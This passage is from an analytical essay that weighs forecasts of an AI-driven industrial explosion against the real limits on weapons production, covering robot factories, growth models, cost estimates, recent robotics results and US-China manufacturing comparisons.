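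A stronger objection to the analogy is that guided weapons are more complex than most munitions of the 1940s. Most munitions then were metal cases filled with explosive, and ordinary machine shops could make the cases. Carmakers produced almost 90% of American air-dropped bombs, and a tableware company made bazooka parts. The components that were hardest to make, such as engines and navigation equipment, were mostly in aircraft and ships that could be used more than once. A guided missile destroys its engine, sensors and computer when it hits, so factories have to make a new set for every shot.

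These parts also come from specialized suppliers that a car factory can't easily replace. The number of contractors making American tactical missiles fell from 13 to three in the 1990s. Lockheed Martin's Australian branch estimates that developing the capacity to make GMLRS rocket seekers in Australia could take five to 10 years. Cheap drones and the Fury are closer to the weapons of the 1940s because their parts are easy to source. Hacker recommends designing new weapons for easy production when existing ones can't be built in large numbers. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a later study from the same think tank, calls for mobilization plans that could increase production in peacetime as well as in war.

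In the late 1930s, the US made almost a third of the world's manufactured goods. It now makes about 16%, while China makes 29% and produces 12 times as much steel. If a long war again favored the country with the most factories to convert, it would favor China over the US. The US and six large allies together make about 37%, but no single government could order all their car plants to switch to weapons, and some parts would have to cross an ocean that China could contest.

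## Forecasts that AI will multiply weapons production

American factories raised yearly aircraft output sixteenfold between 1940 and 1944, partly by taking workers, steel and machines from civilian industry. Several forecasters expect AI to start a longer and eventually faster expansion, because factories run by AI and staffed by robots could build more factories and robots without more human workers. They call this feedback loop an industrial explosion. If they are right, the lead times of the 2020s are a poor guide to how fast weapons will arrive in the 2030s.

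### Robot factories and a decisive lead

The best-known military version of the argument is in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, to do the work of a billion or more scientists and engineers and produce a century of military advances in less than a decade. Once it had solved robotics, he predicted, robot factories would multiply and build "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones."

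Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in AI could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The two sides had roughly similar numbers of troops and tanks, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes the outcome to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, stealth and sensors.

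Aschenbrenner's Gulf War analogy leaves out production. By 1991 the coalition had spent years buying the weapons it used and training crews to operate them. With only designs and a few prototypes, it would have fought with older equipment. Aschenbrenner accepts that unknown frictions could slow things down, but he doesn't estimate a lead time for any weapon.

The essay's suggestion that economies might grow by tens of percent a year is also modest compared with later forecasts. At 30% annual growth, output doubles every 2.6 years, so a line making 2,000 Patriot interceptors a year in 2030 would need about 24 years to reach a million a year. Even if output doubled every year, it would need nine years. A government could reach that rate sooner by devoting a much larger share of industry to interceptors, as the US did with aircraft in the 1940s.

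Aschenbrenner also suggests that even a lead of months might be enough, without any new factories, if superhuman hacking could shut down a rival's forces. Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that advanced AI is most likely to outperform people in cyberattacks. But Weisiger points out that hackers have no reliable way into systems cut off from outside networks, and that cyberattacks have not disabled Ukraine, although Russia has had strong reasons to try.

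### How robots would come to build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, divides the process into three stages.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs it. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them and reorganize the whole factory around what it learned. Forethought estimates that this would make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, by bringing average workers and firms closer to the best ones. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Together, these factors would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

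This stage matters most for the next few years because it doesn't need better robots. But the estimate looks high. The best firms may owe much of their advantage to better machines or products, which advice can't supply. Reorganization can bring large gains, as it did when Boeing's B-17 plant more than tripled its output per worker during World War II, but that took years and started from methods close to handcraft. Doubling the number of workers would also do little for a missile whose output is limited by a single seeker plant or a queue for rocket motors.

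In the second stage, robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more of themselves. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimates, using two methods, that the number of self-replicating robots would initially double in about a year.

The first way compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note has "bn" for both, an obvious typo), so they would need about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth. Forethought then assumes superhuman management could cut this time by a factor of two to four.

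The second method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot working around the clock at twice the human pace would do the work of six people earning $40,000 a year each, which is worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The added expense of building new factories quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheaper design and management lowers it to about one year.

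Neither calculation is very reliable. Much of what manufacturers produce is food, drugs and clothing, which can't be used to build a new factory, and the speed-up from AI management is a guess. Without that speed-up, the first method gives two years.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build almost anything and double in number in days or weeks. Forethought bases that estimate on how fast animals such as fruit flies and rats multiply. Nobody knows how to build such machines, so this stage has little bearing on weapons in the next decade.

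### Calculating how fast an economy could copy itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), written for the newsletter AI Frontiers. Binder assumes that AI can do all the work people do, including controlling robots, but that technology otherwise stays as it was in 2017. Binder then calculates how fast machines and factories could reproduce themselves if people reinvested all the output.

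It relies on input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and Cold War planners used it to study how fast industry could mobilize. The balance for a growing economy is:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the yearly output of each industry, Ax is the material the industries use up, Dx is the output that replaces worn-out equipment, and Bx is the total stock of machines and buildings they need. The growth rate, g, is the fastest at which output can cover materials, replacements and additions to that stock.

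Suppose an economy has one industry, in which each dollar of yearly output uses 40 cents of materials and requires a dollar's worth of machines, a tenth of which wear out every year. If all the remaining output goes into additional machines, the yearly growth rate g satisfies 1 = 0.4 + 0.1 + g, so g is 0.5. Growing continuously at 50% a year, the economy doubles in about 1.4 years.

A longer technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives results for the real tables and adds costs one at a time. Each row below also includes the costs from the rows above it.

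| What the calculation includes | Years to double, today's working hours | Years to double, running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots at $30,000 each, plus computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Slow construction matters less than the earlier cases might suggest, and it is not by itself a good reason to dismiss the forecast. Even if money were tied up in unfinished buildings for two years on average, the economy would still double in about a year and a half. Because builders add materials gradually, a two-year average means each building takes about four years to finish, which is longer than MP Materials expects to need for its large magnet factory.

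The assumption of full automation is much more important. Binder argues that a few tasks that can't be automated would not change the result much. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because those freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one. Amdahl's law gives the same limit for a process that is 95% automated. But the freed workers must be able to do the remaining work. If it includes inspecting reactor welds or certifying explosives, the time needed for training could limit weapons production long before output had grown 20-fold.

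Input-output tables also average over thousands of products. They treat a dollar of one chemical much like a dollar of another in the same industry, so they don't show that a single American plant makes the oxidizer for solid rocket motors. A fast-growing economy could build a second plant, but someone would still have to qualify its product. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised a similar concern about the most advanced computer chips. Binder doubted that these chips would be the bottleneck but had not investigated in detail.

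### The first few years

Today's economy can't immediately start doubling every year, because it makes too few of the goods used to produce other goods. Machinery is about 1% of current American output but would be 17% in an economy with the mix of output that grows fastest. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition and finds that machinery and metals could double within months, while electricity and other utilities would take about four years to double the first time and about two years the next. Binder considers utilities the best single measure of the economy's overall size.

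This gives a government that wants weapons a difficult choice between making them now and expanding production first. The quickest way to produce a large amount of almost anything is to build machines that make more machines, then switch to the final product, because a final product such as a missile can't help build the next factory.

Suppose a country's factories could double every year if they made only more factories. If the country makes only weapons from the start, it produces four years' worth in four years. If it spends three years expanding and then switches to weapons, it produces eight years' worth, at the original rate, in the fourth year alone. But if war breaks out after two years, the first approach has produced two years' worth of weapons and the second has produced none. A country that expects a war soon therefore can't take full advantage of the growth rates in these forecasts.

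In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by a group of AI forecasters, converting existing factories shortens the early phase. In the version where the AI race continues, superintelligent AI takes over car plants and uses them to make robots, following the model of American industry's conversion in the Second World War. The scenario cites Ford, which was building a bomber an hour about three years after it began designing its plant, and guesses that the process could be about five times faster with superintelligent AI directing it. Conversion would then take roughly seven months and lead to production of about a million robots a month.

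Ford's Willow Run bomber plant is an odd precedent for conversion, since it was a new factory on a rural site. Recent conversions give the scenario better support. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, found that companies can re-equip an American car plant in six to ten months. Ford converted a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Ordinary human managers ran those projects, so seven months for an assembly plant seems plausible.

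The parts would be harder to get. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world currently makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of them went to humanoids, while the scenario needs 12 million. The world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. Their estimate excludes help from superintelligent AI and from robots that build robots, so it doesn't rule the scenario out.

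Other forecasts for robots differ widely. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* forecasts hundreds of millions of robots at work within eight years of full automation, if factories run day and night. One debater in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working humanoid prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots, citing how slowly driverless taxis spread after the technology worked.

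Drone production could multiply sooner. Manufacturers worldwide made about 16 million drones in 2025, mostly for civilian use, and Denain and Rivière consider 100 to 200 million a year achievable by the end of 2030. Ukraine's manufacturers expanded from small workshops without waiting for large factories.

Denain and Rivière base part of their forecast on earlier surges, including the increase in artillery shell production for Ukraine, when American and European output together grew about 1.7-fold a year. At that pace, American output would have risen from 14,000 shells a month to about 117,000 in four years, but in March 2026 it was 36,000. The early years of a surge are probably a poor guide to the later ones, because manufacturers use their spare capacity first.

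### Cheaper weapons without better robots

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a country could gain a great deal from AI even if robots didn't improve. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The country with the better AI could then afford tens of thousands of missile interceptors in space and enough satellites to track its rival's submarines and mobile launchers, which might make a disarming nuclear strike possible.

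The evidence comes from the accounts of two satellite launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development is 28–48% of their spending, and overhead, such as finance, legal work and sales, is 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% is the direct cost of what they sell. Pimpale considers research and development and overhead mostly or almost entirely thinking work, which AI could do.

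With shares near the middle of those ranges, 38% goes to research and development, 22% to overhead and 40% to production. The second column of figures below cuts both research and development and overhead by 90%. The third also cuts office and engineering labor in production by 90% and the price of parts by 80%. It uses an invented split of the 40% for production into 10 points for manual labor, 10 for office and engineering labor, and 20 for parts.

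| | Cost now | AI does most design and overhead | AI also makes production and parts cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 38 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Overhead | 22 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Production | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 46 | 21 |
| Reduction | – | 2.2 times | 4.8 times |

Automating the design and office work therefore cuts the product's cost by a factor of about 2.2, or roughly 1.8 to 2.6 depending on which company's cost shares one uses. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by 90%, from 40 to 4.

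Pimpale replies that the price of parts also includes a lot of design labor. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers research and qualification tests, and the manufacturer has few sales over which to spread those costs.

That is a good argument for cheaper parts, which the last column of the table allows for, but the result is still less than fivefold because the manual labor alone costs 10. To reach tenfold, the manufacturer would need a simpler product, a much higher volume or the better robots that Pimpale's forecast is supposed to do without. Qualification is also partly physical, since somebody has to shake the star tracker, heat it and put it in a vacuum. The launch companies may be a favorable sample too, because young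 firms developing new rockets spend more on design, relative to production, than a factory that has made the same missile for ten years.

Pimpale expects larger savings in defense than in commercial space, because military contracts require more documents and workers with security clearances. If so, the starting share for overhead should be higher than 22%. But even if thinking work makes up more of the total cost, savings on it couldn't bring that total below the cost of materials and manual work.

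Even a tenfold reduction might not have the effect on deterrence that Pimpale describes. In the article's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and a 2.2-fold cut would leave it at about $4.6 million.

Lower costs also shorten lead times only indirectly. If a Patriot interceptor cost half as much, the Army could order twice as many with the same money, but the first would still take about 24 months and the extra missiles would lengthen the queue. The wait would shorten if, for example, the government spent the savings on a second motor plant or on stockpiling missiles before it needed them.

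### When design is cheap and factories are scarce

Writing for the Modern War Institute, Sean Lavelle draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar assumptions about AI. Lavelle supposes that AI can do anything a person can do with a laptop and an internet connection. Good ideas and designs would then be plentiful and would no longer distinguish one military from another. Laboratories, production lines, test ranges and battlefield reports would be scarce, and AI would need them to test its ideas and turn them into weapons.

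Lavelle wants the US to invest in these before the AI arrives. Lavelle argues that the military should regularly buy large numbers of cheap weapons with short service lives, and pay for them partly by spending less on maintaining old ones. This would keep factories busy and give them practice at changing designs. Lavelle also wants the military to build the capacity to make drones now, even if the software that flies them is still poor, so that the hardware is ready when the software improves. The Fury program is doing something like this.

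Another argument is that an AI lead may not last. Lavelle cites DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that came close to OpenAI's best model at the time by using a similar reasoning technique. Copying a rival's motor plants takes longer than copying an idea, which can spread to another country in days, because the plants have to be built.

Weisiger adds that an AI-equipped military would still lose equipment quickly against a capable opponent, because any weapon that gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target. The speed at which factories can replace those losses would therefore limit what the AI could achieve.

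Lavelle gives no figures, and the argument depends on robots staying clumsy. Binder thinks they won't. People have controlled machines remotely for decades to handle radioactive material, work underwater and perform surgery, so the mechanical parts are good enough when a competent mind directs them. If AI can provide that direction, factory labor will become abundant soon after design labor, and factories will be easier to build. Lavelle's advice would still be sound for the years when AI can design weapons but not make them. The two disagree mainly about how many years that will be.

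### What robots could do in late 2026

Some of the best recent evidence came on November 10, 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new model for controlling robots. DeepMind had tried the model on a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One AI model kept track of the job while another controlled the arms and hands. The system succeeded 96% of the time, but Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long each took or how fast the line was moving, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技.

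If a 96% success rate applies to each bracket, a robot filling a container with 20 brackets would get all of them right only about 44% of the time. That may be acceptable if the robot detects its mistakes and tries again, or if a person checks the container.

Results on other tasks were mixed but much better than the earlier model's. The Chinese outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, and from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table. The robot swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, a task the earlier model had never completed.

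General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent. Binder notes that they already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Other AI systems, trained on recordings of people operating machines remotely, can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers.

Sorting brackets is fairly similar to some of the work in a weapons factory. A robot that can do it reliably could bring parts to the Fury's assembly line or move empty shell bodies between machines. If robots let Anduril run its line for three shifts instead of one, output could triple without a larger building, provided that the supply of engines and other parts also tripled.

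Other munitions work is much further from being automated. Assembling a Stinger by hand requires fine movements and an understanding of when a joint feels wrong. A robot that drops one part in 25 would be unacceptable in a plant that fills shells with explosive. Submarine construction may be hardest, because a welder has to reach awkward joints in a crowded compartment, make welds that pass X-ray inspection, and adapt when the pipes aren't where the drawing shows them. Factory robots have welded car bodies for decades, but they repeat programmed movements on parts held in exactly the same place.

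The toolbox result is a reason not to assume that such jobs will stay out of reach for long, because one new model almost always succeeded where its predecessor never had. Still, the Navy would have to qualify a robot welder as it does a human one, and by Binder's own account the first doubling of the economy would take several years after robots could do every job.

### A lead in AI against a lead in factories

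The US currently leads China in AI models but trails it in manufacturing. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had been an average of about seven months behind the best American ones since 2023. China's share of world manufacturing is nearly twice that of the US, and its advantage is much larger in some of the industries that matter here. Vision of Humanity reports that Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the US, and that Chinese firms had close to 90% of the world market for humanoids in 2025. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the US has in total.

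Binder writes that "a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production." That is correct if the two countries begin with equal output and grow equally fast. The ratio changes if one starts with more factories or can build new ones sooner.

Suppose that Country A leads in AI and Country B starts with 1.8 times A's industrial output, about the ratio of China's manufacturing to America's. Both start to expand as soon as their AI is good enough to run the expansion, so B starts later by the length of A's lead. Once the first new factories open, output in both countries doubles every d months. After both have begun to grow, A's output as a multiple of B's is:

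2^(h/d) / 1.8

Here h is A's effective head start in months. It equals A's lead in AI, plus the time B needs to open its first new factories, minus the time A needs to open its own.

Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The table uses nine months for B. For A, it uses nine months, 24 months for a new factory, or eight months for converting a car plant. The slower growth rate, doubling every 2.5 years, is about the rate Lockheed needs to reach its 2030 target for Patriot interceptors.

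| A's lead in AI | Months to first new output, A and B | Effective head start | A's output relative to B's, doubling yearly | A's output relative to B's, doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 9 and 9 | 7 months | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 7 months | 24 and 9 | −8 months | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 7 months | 8 and 9 | 8 months | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 24 months | 9 and 9 | 24 months | 2.22 | 0.97 |
| 24 months | 24 and 9 | 9 months | 0.93 | 0.68 |

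With a seven-month lead, A stays behind B in every case. Even if both countries opened new factories equally fast, output would have to double about every eight months for A to catch up. In the second row, A reaches the necessary AI first, but B starts growing first because it builds factories 15 months faster. Converting car plants removes that disadvantage, although A would have fewer plants to convert.

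A two-year lead is enough only if growth is fast and A can build about as quickly as B. If B started with four times A's output instead of 1.8 times, doubling yearly during a two-year head start would only bring A's output level with B's.

The growth rates could also differ. Binder expects China to grow somewhat faster than the US in such an expansion because its economy relies more on human labor, which robots would replace, but couldn't find reliable Chinese data. Suppose A has a two-year lead, B starts with 1.8 times the output and neither has to wait for its first factories, but A doubles its output every 18 months and B every 12. A overtakes B about 15 months after A starts expanding and falls behind about three and a half years after that same start. A's lead would then be useful mainly during the roughly two years when its output is higher. In Forethought's *When will AI transform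 the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill consider a similar outcome, in which an authoritarian state loses the race to advanced AI but still achieves industrial dominance.

These figures describe total industrial output, not weapons. A could make up a shortfall by giving the military a larger share, as the US did in the 1940s. China could worsen A's position by withholding minerals that the new factories need. The calculation also treats an AI lead as a number of months, but the gap in ability that those months represent could grow. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese laboratory is only two months behind in August 2027, but its AI speeds up research tenfold while the American company's speeds it up 25-fold.

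Better weapons could also outweigh greater numbers. In the first row of the table, A's weapons would need to be only about 1.2 times as effective as B's to make up for its lower output. But a better design helps only once the weapons are delivered. If both countries have the same lead time, a seven-month lead in design makes A the only one with the new missile for seven months, though a longer lead time for A could use up that advantage. In those seven months, A would receive 350 new missiles at 50 a month, while B, at 1.8 times that rate, would receive 630 older ones.

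CSIS's *Reindustrialization and Great Power Competition* argues that a rival may discount even excellent weapons if it expects to outlast a small stockpile. The Pentagon does plan to expand some production very quickly. Under seven-year agreements announced in February 2026, Tomahawk production is to rise from 60 a year to 1,000. If that takes the full seven years, output will double about every 1.7 years. That is close to the rates in Binder's calculations, and it doesn't depend on robots. However, Tomahawk production is starting from an unusually low rate, and the agreements depend on annual funding from Congress.

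In a short war, none of these growth rates would matter much. If a country's weapons output began doubling annually on the first day of a six-month war, the country would produce only about 20% more weapons during the war than if output had stayed level. A country with a lead of a few months in AI would probably gain more by improving the software of the weapons it already had than by expanding production.
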